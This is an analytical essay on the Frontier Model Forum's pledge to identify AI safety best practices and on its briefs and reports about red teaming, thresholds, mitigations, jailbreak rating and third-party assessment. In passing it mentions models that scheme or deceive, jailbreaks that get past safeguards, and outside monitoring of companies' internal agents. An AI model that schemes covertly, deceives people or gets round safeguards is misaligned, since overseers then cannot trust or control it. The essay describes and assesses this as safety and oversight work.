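# The Frontier Model Forum's pledge to identify and share best practices, and the publications that followed

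## What the companies promised in 2023 and what they published

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. It is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

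A "frontier model" is, loosely, one of the most capable models of its time. The founders defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, covers only models that nobody has yet built. The Forum has since adopted a more usable definition for deciding who may join. It now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

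### The wording of the pledge

In their joint announcement, Anthropic (2023) and the other three founders set the Forum four objectives: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge about risks with governments, academics and civil society, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. This section concerns the second objective, which was "Identifying best practices for the responsible development and deployment of frontier models", with the purpose of "helping the public understand the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology".

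The announcement committed the companies to finding and describing best practices, but nothing in it obliged them to follow those practices. The membership criteria included a "strong commitment" to safety and a willingness to join in the Forum's work. The clause about the public also ruled out identifying best practices only in papers read by the four companies' own safety teams.

The founders also made two promises that are easier to check. They said the Forum would benefit the whole field by, among other things, "developing a public library of solutions to support industry best practices and standards", but did not explain what they meant by a solution. Under safety research, they promised an initial "strong focus" on a second public library, of technical evaluations and benchmarks. An evaluation here is a structured test of whether a model could cause or assist serious harm, and a benchmark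 is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models.

Neither the library of solutions nor the library of tests has appeared. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page had headings for issue briefs, technical reports, research updates, public comments, testimony and news, but no collection of solutions or tests. The Forum seems to have dropped the idea early. In its *Year in Review* (2023), published five months after the founding, executive director Chris Meserole listed the plans for 2024 as research grants, an advisory board, white papers and new members.

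Some material that might have gone into the second library does exist. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum added a reading list to a brief on biological risk, a table of 18 public papers, blog posts and model documents that describe or mention such tests. The AI Safety Fund, a research fund the Forum helped set up, also supported two benchmarks. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses and is available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which were still awaiting a review for hazardous information when the annual report came out. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions further evaluation datasets that came out of the members' information-sharing agreement. The Forum hoped to share more about them later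 that year.

Publishing test questions about biological weapons may help an attacker, and the questions may end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil the test. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the questions private, but they applied equally in July 2023, when the companies promised a public library. They also don't explain why the library of solutions is missing.

The Frontier Model Forum has also changed the objective itself. Its *Our mission* page now lists three mandates in place of the four objectives, and the first is to "Identify best practices and support standards development for frontier AI safety and security". The September 2024 version of the page already included the work on standards, but the mandate covered only "safety". The Forum later added "security", which covers protecting models against theft and tampering, and it now refers to national security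 as well as public safety.

The Forum's stated aims have narrowed in both the risks they cover and the audience they address. In 2023 the founders wanted practices that would mitigate "a wide range of potential risks". The Forum now concentrates on significant risks to public safety and security, naming chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyber threats. That focus excludes disinformation and discrimination, which the original wording could well have covered. The clause about public understanding has also gone. In August 2026, the Forum's home page described its work on best practices as developing a shared understanding of "threat models, evaluations, thresholds and mitigations". The Forum still aims to protect the public but no longer names it as an audience. This looks more like drift than a decision, since as late as August 2024 the Forum described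 itself as "especially committed" to sharing what it was learning with the general public.

A fair judge should hold the companies to the 2023 wording, because that is what they promised. The later mandate is mostly useful for explaining why the publications cover the topics they do.

### The publications

The Forum mainly publishes issue briefs and technical reports. An issue brief is a short paper on one question, often labeled "preliminary". A technical report is longer and covers how to carry out one part of a safety framework, which is a company's published rules for what it will test, what level of danger it will act on, and how it will respond.

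A few other terms recur in the titles. Red teaming means probing an AI system for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or weaknesses. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a company must test further or add safeguards. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Third-party assessment is testing or review by people outside the developer. "AI-bio" refers to the overlap of AI and biology, especially the danger that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon.

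The Frontier Model Forum published 12 briefs and four reports in roughly its first two years, all listed on its *Publications* page as of October 2025.

| Date | Title | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Oct 2023 | What is Red Teaming? | Brief |
| 2 May 2024 | Measuring Training Compute | Brief |
| 31 Jul 2024 | Foundational Security Practices | Brief |
| 31 Jul 2024 | Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | Brief |
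| 8 Nov 2024 | Components of Safety Frameworks | Brief |
| 22 Nov 2024 | AI for Cyber Defense | Brief |
| 20 Dec 2024 | Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | Brief |
| 20 Dec 2024 | Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations | Brief |
| 7 Feb 2025 | Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks | Brief |
| 18 Mar 2025 | Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations | Brief |
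| 22 Apr 2025 | Frontier Capability Assessments | Report |
| 12 May 2025 | Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds | Brief |
| 18 Jun 2025 | Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks | Report |
| 30 Jun 2025 | Frontier Mitigations | Report |
| 30 Jul 2025 | Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations | Brief |
| 4 Aug 2025 | Third-Party Assessments | Report |

The Forum published at a very uneven pace. The founders named best practices as one of three areas of focus "over the coming year", and when that year ended on 26 July 2024, the Forum had published two briefs. It published two more five days later, and 12 of the 16 items appeared in the nine months from November 2024.

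The second brief came more than six months after the first, most likely because the Forum barely existed as an organisation. It announced Meserole's appointment in October 2023, and in December Meserole was still assembling a team. The other long gap, from 4 August 2025 to 27 January 2026, is harder to explain because the Forum had staff and workstreams by then. It sent a comment to the US standards agency NIST in September and announced research grants in December, but it published no brief or report for nearly six months. A charitable explanation is that it had finished the work it had planned. When the Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it said that three more would follow, on risk taxonomies and thresholds, on mitigations and on third-party assessments, and all three were out within four months.

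Publication picked up again in 2026. By September the Forum had added six briefs, on monitoring models' written reasoning, adversarial distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs), incident reporting, the security of AI agents, testing in several languages, and agents that use biological tools. It had also added a fifth technical report, on managing advanced cyber risks, and a short research update on nuclear security, bringing the totals to 18 briefs and five reports. In November the Forum proposed a scheme for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the scheme as a preliminary version 1.0, open to public comment until 21 December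 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

Half of the 16 items in the table, four briefs and all four reports, belong to the Forum's work on safety frameworks. That subject came largely from outside the Forum. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include all six firms that now make up the Forum.

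The full text of the voluntary commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company's central promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It would also explain how the company chose the thresholds, how it would keep risks below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation was enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Signatories promised to be publicly transparent about all this, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also promised to "contribute to and take into account emerging best practice", but did not specify whose practice they meant.

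The companies had agreed to write a kind of document of which few examples existed, with a deadline nine months away, and the Forum was well placed to help. Meserole said on the day that the Forum looked forward to helping "turn the commitments into practice", and by August it had begun work on the common elements of frameworks. The brief on components came out in November 2024 and the one on thresholds in February 2025, the month of the deadline. All four technical reports came out after the deadline, so the published versions could inform revisions of the companies' frameworks but not the first versions.

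Four more companies joined the commitments later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including all six Forum members. Those without one included Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Three tests

Judging the Forum's publications by their substance, independence and influence is more useful than defending it with a count of 23 briefs and reports in under three years, or attacking it over the two missing libraries. A count gives a short preliminary taxonomy the same weight as a long report, and four of the first 12 briefs have "preliminary" in the title. A single page that every developer followed would be worth more than the whole list. Since the pledge was only to "identify" best practices, a generous reader could say that the companies kept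 it with the first brief, in October 2023.

The test of substance is whether a developer could act on the text and an outsider could check that it did. To take two invented examples, advice to repeat tests whenever a model's training compute has grown fourfold, and to publish the date of each round, would pass because a developer would know what to do and a journalist could check whether it was done. Advice to repeat the tests at suitable intervals would fail because nothing a developer did could violate it. A text can also partly pass, if it gives engineers plenty to work with but leaves outsiders nothing to check.

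The publications would count as independent only if people outside the member firms had some power over the content, whether to choose a topic, insist on a finding that a member disliked, or publish a dissent. Consultation alone would not be enough, because a firm can ignore the advice it asks for. An industry body that failed this test could still publish accurate and useful papers, since the member firms know more than anyone else about how they test their models. But readers would have less reason to trust the papers on questions where safety costs the members money.

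A Forum publication had influence if someone acted differently because of it. Good evidence would be a company revising its framework and crediting a Forum report, or a regulator adopting a Forum definition. Resemblance alone is not enough, especially given the timing. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, a month before the Forum published anything, and OpenAI adopted one the same year. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks after the Seoul summit, which could also explain most of them. Legal requirements are another possible explanation. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In its annual report,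 the Forum credits itself with "a key role in pioneering" such frameworks. That is hard to reconcile with the dates of its publications, though the members' experts may well have exchanged ideas in its working groups long before anything was published.

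## What the briefs and reports tell a developer to do

Most of what the Forum's briefs and reports say either defines a term or describes what the member firms already do. They contain few instructions that an outsider could catch a developer breaking. The most exact ones explain how to count the computing power used in training. The papers are much vaguer about how to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards.

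### Red teaming

The Frontier Model Forum's first brief, *What is Red Teaming?*, opens by defining red teaming as a "structured process" that covers a system's data and infrastructure as well as the model's outputs. A definition was useful because the term came from cybersecurity, where it means imitating a realistic attack, and AI companies were using it more loosely. The rest of the brief is four case studies, one from each founding company.

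Microsoft tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in two stages. In the first, more than 20 of its experts, in fields from law to security, probed the model without any of Microsoft's safeguards to find as many kinds of failure as they could. In the second, more than 50 experts tested Bing chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds with safeguards in place, and still found new risks. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields including chemistry, nuclear risks, education and fairness, and gave them early versions of GPT-4.

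Google DeepMind automated its testing. One language model wrote questions, a chat version of the company's Gopher model answered them, and a scoring model picked out the harmful answers. The Frontier Model Forum says this found about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts and taught them to get past its models' safeguards. In most areas the models only occasionally produced detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, but in some they did so frequently.

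For two of its four cases, the October 2023 brief refers to earlier publications, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and a Google DeepMind research paper. The Microsoft case is probably the most useful to another company because it shows why a team should test both the raw model and the finished product.

Anthropic's case study comes closest to a procedure. A developer first works with specialists to define the threats, the barriers that currently stop an attacker, and tasks that would reveal whether a model can overcome those barriers. The specialists then probe the model, and the developer turns their findings into repeatable tests. A competent team could follow these steps, but the brief doesn't specify how many experts or hours are enough, or what finding should delay a release. Anthropic itself called red teaming "presently more art than science". The four exercises also differ so much that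 a developer could defend almost any exercise of its own by citing one of them.

### Counting computing power

The Frontier Model Forum's second brief, *Measuring Training Compute*, comes closest to offering substantive guidance. Some proposed safety rules would apply only above a certain amount of training compute, which requires an agreed way of counting it. The brief recommends seven principles. Developers should count every arithmetic operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. They should leave out operations repeated only to save memory, and versions of the model that they discard. Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer need only report the best one in each period, such as every six months.

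An auditor with the training records could check most of this, but there is a large gap in how the total is estimated. The Forum lets a developer either calculate it from the model's design or multiply the days of chip use by the chips' peak speed. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the second figure would be about twice the first, a difference far larger than the 5% tolerance. The second method errs on the side of caution, and the Forum calls the first more precise, but it doesn't say when a developer must use the first.

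### Testing and transparency

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* of July 2024 makes six recommendations. Developers should draw on experts in the relevant field, test whole systems as well as the models in them, and consider measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. They should also word each question in several ways, because small changes in wording can change the results, and test for both ordinary use and deliberate attack. Finally, they should take a "nuanced approach" to transparency.

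Two of the six recommendations, to test the complete system and to test under attack, are fairly easy to check because a developer either did so or didn't. The advice on wording is sound but doesn't specify how many versions to use. Nobody could break the advice to "consider" marginal risk, since thinking about it briefly would be enough to comply.

The last recommendation is a good one, despite its name. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of a test's questions and keeping the rest hidden, so that outside experts can judge the test without giving future models all the answers. The Forum could have done the same with the library of tests it promised. Publishing harmless samples would have largely answered the objections to such a library.

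The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, mostly defines terms. It distinguishes tests of the most a model can do before safeguards are added, tests of how well the safeguards work, and "uplift studies", which compare people with and without access to a model. It also contains one of the more usable instructions in the collection, which is that developers should repeat their safeguard tests whenever they change the mix of training data or the safeguards, train the model further, add a new tool, or build the model into a larger system. An outsider who knew the dates of those changes could ask for the corresponding test results.

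### The parts of a safety framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (November 2024) lists five parts that a framework should have: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. Governance includes making sure that the company follows its own rules.

The Forum's advice on frameworks works well as a checklist, because anyone can read a company's framework and see whether a part is missing. The contents of each part are harder to judge, because the Forum qualifies much of its advice with "as appropriate". As an example of how often to test, it suggests a new assessment after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in "capabilities on relevant dimensions". Unlike computing power, capability in general has no unit, so it's unclear what a fourfold increase would be.

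The most consequential item is a stated commitment to pause "development or deployment to the public" if the risks remain too high after mitigation. Taken literally, the "or" would let a company promise only to withhold a model from the public while it continued developing it. Elsewhere in the same brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes the commitment as "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". Both versions are weaker than the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigation can't reduce the risks enough. An outsider could check that a framework contains the commitment, but would struggle to show that a company had broken it.

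### Thresholds

A developer that commits to pausing needs a well-chosen threshold for when to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, compares four ways of setting one.

Compute thresholds are easy to measure, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But training compute doesn't determine how dangerous a model is, so the Forum recommends using compute thresholds only as a first filter. Risk thresholds limit the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour. They relate most directly to what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI, which has no long record of accidents to learn from.

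A capability threshold is an ability that a model should not have without safeguards in place, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such abilities now, although the amount of harm also depends on how people can use the model. To apply an outcome-based threshold, which is Meta's approach, a developer starts with an intolerable outcome, identifies ways an attacker might cause it, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of them.

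In one brief, the Frontier Model Forum reasonably argues that capability thresholds are an effective compromise because they are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute is. But the brief recommends no particular threshold and leaves open how a developer should decide whether a model has crossed one.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on thresholds describes two decisions that companies usually make in sequence. A company first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. If so, the company adds safeguards and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta's framework gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of such an ability, which a company could turn into a test. The standards for the second decision are less precise. OpenAI asked whether safeguards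 "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asked whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

The report also discusses what a company should compare a model's risk with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company refuses to release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 5 percentage points over what is already available. Five successive models that each add 2 points would all pass, although together they would add 10. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". If the company instead compared every model with what was available on a fixed date before the first release, the third would fail. But with a fixed date, a careful company might have to hold back a model while its rivals sell equally capable ones with weaker safeguards.

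Among the Forum's members, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon looked at what a model added to existing tools. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to reconsider their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones, although each promised to remain more protective than that competitor. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

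The Frontier Model Forum called this an open question, though it was an obvious subject for a recommendation because all six companies were members and the problem is largely one of coordination. The Forum mentioned one possible approach, in which developers commit to being at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. But such a commitment wouldn't prevent the standard from falling across the whole industry at once.

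### Safeguards, biology and security

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on mitigations is a good survey for engineers. It sorts safeguards into five families: limiting what a model knows, training it to behave well, detecting and blocking misuse, controlling who has access, and helping outsiders defend themselves. The report openly describes the weaknesses of each. For example, filtering dangerous material out of the training data can also remove useful science, and training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying ability in place.

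The report also describes how developers test safeguards, individually and in combination. Many give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so that the results err on the side of caution. A developer could learn a lot from the report about building a system that detects misuse. But the report doesn't set a level of performance that the safeguards should reach, so an outsider has no figure to hold the developer to.

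Judging by the titles the Frontier Model Forum lists, four shorter briefs apply the same approach to biology, and two others deal with security and cyber defense.

### Three ways of assessing a model

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's technical report of April 2025, describes three methods for finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability. The thresholds brief, published two months earlier, had left open how to do this.

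The type of assessment that takes the least work is a relative assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already cleared. If the new model is less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards, it should be safe too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can apply the same ones. The comparison relies mainly on automated benchmarks and takes a few days. It works badly if both models score close to 100%, because the scores then don't show which model is more capable.

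A bottleneck assessment looks for a specific skill whose absence would stop an attacker. For example, experts might conclude that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills. The developer then tests whether the model can supply those skills. The work takes between a few days and a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. The method's weakness is that if the experts pick the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way.

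The most realistic method is a threat simulation. The developer has novices attempt a safe imitation of a long stretch of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much more often those with the model succeed. This avoids guessing which skill matters most. But it is very expensive, and a study with few participants may miss a real effect. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a negative result may reflect the design of the experiment rather than the limits of the model.

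The three methods form a rough sequence, from screening that takes few resources to experiments that take many. A developer moves to the next method if the previous one cannot rule out danger, so the standard for ruling it out largely determines how far through the sequence the developer goes.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has already cleared a model that scored 61% on a biology test of 200 questions, and its new model scores 52% on the same test. These figures are invented. The new model appears to be weaker by 9 percentage points, but with only 200 questions some of that gap could be luck. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

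√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −1 to 19 points. It includes zero, so by this standard the test does not show that the new model is weaker.

A developer in a hurry could get around that result in several ways. It could run a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new model is weaker. At the common 5% level, the new model would then count as weaker. It could instead test whether the new model is no more than 2 points stronger, which the interval comfortably supports. It could also compare the two models question by question, which often gives a narrower interval because both models tend to find the same questions hard. Each of these methods is legitimate, but a developer that chooses among them after seeing the scores can probably get the answer it wants.

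The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to account for statistical uncertainty, to run a test several times with varied prompts, and to consider how close a model might be to a threshold. It notes that developers may set in advance the size of improvement that triggers a fuller assessment, and that they may prefer to test too many models rather than too few. It does not specify a confidence level, a minimum number of questions or an acceptable margin, and says that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid".

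It is fair not to impose one margin on every developer, because two points might mean nothing on one benchmark and a good deal on another, and benchmark scores are only loosely linked to real danger. But the Forum could still have recommended that each developer choose its own margin, write it down before testing and publish it with the results. The report says that "some developers" may "at times" choose to write down their method of analysis in advance, and adds that this may sometimes be undesirable because the science is so new.

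The larger gap is that the report does not give detailed guidance on when capabilities become concerning enough to require more safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this at the end of the report and leaves it to future work.

### Rating jailbreaks

The Jailbreak Rating Framework of November 2026 is more exact. It covers jailbreaks that unlock a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum combines scores in four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two cover what a jailbreak unlocks, and the other two cover how easily an attacker could find and use it.

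Anthropic had published an early draft of a severity framework earlier in 2026, with four similar measures. SecurityBrief UK explained that capability gain in that draft means help beyond what public tools and sources already offer, and breadth means the same jailbreak works for many kinds of task. The four scores add up to an initial rating from informational to critical.

A common scale lets outsiders check a company's ratings. If a company calls a jailbreak minor, a researcher who knows the details can score it independently and challenge the company on a particular category. This improves on the red-teaming brief, which offered no way to compare findings. But the Frontier Model Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings correspond to real differences in risk. Until it knows, a company that rates its own jailbreaks leniently can plausibly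 attribute the discrepancy to a difference of judgment.

The framework is also narrower in scope than the earlier papers. It helps a company decide which known jailbreaks to fix first, but the announcement sets no deadline for fixing even the worst of them. A developer also needs to know how capable a model must be at cyberattacks before it requires extra safeguards, and there is less sign of progress on that question. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks "can be challenging". Its members had promised in Seoul nearly two years earlier to set thresholds for severe risks. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the leading companies' frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

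## Who controlled the publications, and what they say about outside assessors

The member firms pay for the Forum, appoint its board and supply most of the expertise behind its papers. Outside experts have advised on some of those papers, but there is no sign that any of them could require a change or publish a dissent. The publications are therefore not independent of the firms. This matters most for the report on third-party assessments, in which the firms describe how outsiders might check the firms' own work.

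### The board and the money

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report for 2024-2025 lists six board members, one from each member firm. Four work in policy or public affairs, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services. Nobody on the board comes from a university, a government or a civil society group.

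That follows from the Forum's rules, under which each voting member appoints one director. The rule is in the Forum's tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces. The same filing lists four of the five voting directors as "independent", although the founding companies appointed all four. On this form, the word means roughly that the Forum didn't pay them or do business with them.

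Membership dues made up $2,000,000 of the Forum's $2,001,096 in revenue that year. Revenue rose to $3 million the next year, after Amazon and Meta joined. Both totals work out to $500,000 a firm if four firms paid in the first year and six in the second, although the filing doesn't give the fee. On that assumption, no member pays more than the others for a bigger say, but the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if a member left over a paper it disliked.

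The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2024 that its goal was "to inform and educate, not to lobby". That may well be true, but who decides what the papers recommend is a separate question.

### The missing Advisory Board

The founders planned to give outsiders a formal role through an Advisory Board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* said the founders would establish the board "over the coming months", and that it would have "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" and help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. Reuters (2023) reported in October that the Forum would create the board in the coming months. Almost a year later, the Forum's mission page still used the future tense, promising a global board with members from academia and civil society.

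By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had removed that sentence from the page without explanation. The annual report doesn't mention an advisory board either, and the Forum appears never to have formed one.

An advisory board could have influenced which subjects the Forum took up, though it would not have had a veto over the papers. Its members could have complained in public if the Forum ignored them. The board might, for example, have asked what happened to the two public libraries.

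### Authors and reviewers

The posts listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page carry the organisation's byline, and the text of the briefs on evaluations, safety frameworks and biology identifies no individual author or outside reviewer. Some biosecurity experts may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but those reasons hardly apply to someone who commented on a list of the parts of a safety framework. The Forum did name all ten panelists from an event it held in Paris in February 2025.

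The member firms almost certainly wrote much of the first brief themselves. The Forum had only just hired its executive director when the brief came out and, according to Siviq's copy of the filing, did not make its next hire until March 2024.

The Forum describes the sources for its later papers only in general terms. It based its July 2024 brief on interviews and workshops with its members' safety experts, and said the series would reflect outside feedback "where possible". In November 2024 it called its brief on safety frameworks "a preliminary consensus among member firms", drawn from the Seoul commitments, the members' own frameworks and unspecified "expert input". The general taxonomy of evaluations, published a month later, drew on the public literature and safety experts "across the Frontier Model Forum".

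Outsiders contributed more to the biology papers. By August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had begun holding workshops with biosecurity experts from academia, industry and government, while its groups on cyber threats and security still consisted of the members' own specialists. These workshops became a regular working group, which informed three briefs. The Forum credits "a diverse group of external experts" with contributing to one of them, the December 2024 taxonomy.

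The Forum did consult experts, which probably improved the papers, but readers can't find out who the experts were, what they objected to or which objections the Forum rejected. Members keep a role even when the Forum asks the public for comments. It will review the comments on its jailbreak framework "in consultation with our members".

### For and against an industry body

The case for letting the companies write the papers is mostly practical. They know how their safeguards fail, what a test costs and how a model behaves before safety training, and an outside body would have needed their permission to learn any of it. Engineers may also be franker with their counterparts at other firms than with critics, and a company is more likely to follow a practice that its staff helped write. The Forum gives a similar justification, that it wants to draw on its members' "technical and operational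 expertise".

The argument against this arrangement is that the firms are defining good practice for themselves. If all six have to agree on a paper, it may also recommend only what they all already do.

Something similar happened with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an "emerging industry consensus" that a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. But four of the six members had additional thresholds in their own frameworks. Anthropic had one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs, and OpenAI and Microsoft each had one for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Amazon and Google DeepMind each had a single threshold in the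 Forum's table, so the consensus matched the frameworks with the fewest thresholds.

The members didn't fully agree even on the shared threshold, because they measured a model's help against different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant" help, so each developer would have to use its own judgment.

In the Forum's defense, it printed the members' thresholds side by side, so readers can see which companies went further. A minimum is also useful to a new developer that has no threshold. But an outside reviewer with the right to publish a dissent could have asked why the Forum didn't recommend that every member cover expert attackers, as several already did.

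### Three uses for outside assessors

The firms have the most direct stake in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), because an outside assessor's findings can embarrass a company or delay a product. The report describes three functions that outside assessors can serve. It doesn't cover wider auditing or checks on whether a company obeys the law.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might repeat a test, judge whether it measures the right thing, or check the whole argument from the results to a decision. For example, if a developer reports that its model fell just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, an outsider could rerun the tests behind that conclusion. METR (2026) did a review of this general kind on the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review and an updated one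 that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

In a robustness assessment, the outsider examines the same safety claims with different methods. The Frontier Model Forum mentions METR's tasks for measuring autonomous research ability and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues its own aims. Robustness assessments also include attempts to break through a model's safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams apply their own methods to questions such as whether the model could deceive people, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

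The Forum stretches the meaning of third-party assessment by writing that it "can also involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the main testing team. A separate internal team may be a good idea, but it isn't a third party.

Supplementation means bringing in outside expertise or labor that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist could help design a test, or a professional hacker could judge whether a model's skills would work in a real attack. The developer uses the results internally. This can improve its tests without giving outsiders more reason to trust them.

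### How much access, and who decides

The Frontier Model Forum says an assessor's access should depend on the task. An assessor who repeats a test may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. For an open-ended assessment, a representative version and the existing documentation "may be sufficient", and a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". The general principle is to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

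That does not go far enough on versions with less safety training. A released model may refuse a dangerous request it could easily answer, so an assessor who sees only refusals learns little about what an attacker could get from the model by jailbreaking or stealing it.

Its reasons for caution are still serious. Every assessor with access to a less protected model is another target for thieves, and detailed documents about safeguards could help someone defeat them. Few organisations can do the work securely and well. Assessors also use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Repeating a large set of tests takes time and computing power.

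These are good reasons to choose assessors carefully and limit what they can take away, but weaker reasons to let each developer decide whether to use assessors at all. Some assessors were also available despite the shortage. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a month before the Forum's report, OpenAI named five outside bodies that had tested its models, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American AI safety institutes. It had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

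The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work. Few people would disagree, since a company can't hand over responsibility for its own product, but the Forum doesn't oblige developers to get outside assessments. It suggests that confirmation of the internal work may be enough for a model far from a threshold, while a model near or past one "might benefit" from tests with different methods as well. But the developer's own staff normally decide how close a model is. If they underestimate its abilities, they may also decide they don't need the outside assessor who could correct them.

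The Forum says it is describing current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", which didn't yet exist. That description is accurate, but the Forum had pledged to identify best practices, and it could have recommended some without a mature standard. For example, it could have asked developers to publish each assessor's name, the version of the model tested, how long the assessor had, and whether the company removed anything from the findings. Publishing these details wouldn't help a thief or require new assessors. Instead, the Forum left the funding of assessors and the rules for sharing their findings to future work.

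It also planned a follow-on paper to relate its three functions to established testing standards. No such paper was on the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications in September 2026.

### Embedded assessors

Several members have since gone further than the Forum's report, which recommended open-ended assessments mainly for models that were on sale or about to be. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. This allowed METR to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, where a model can cause trouble well before it is ready for sale.

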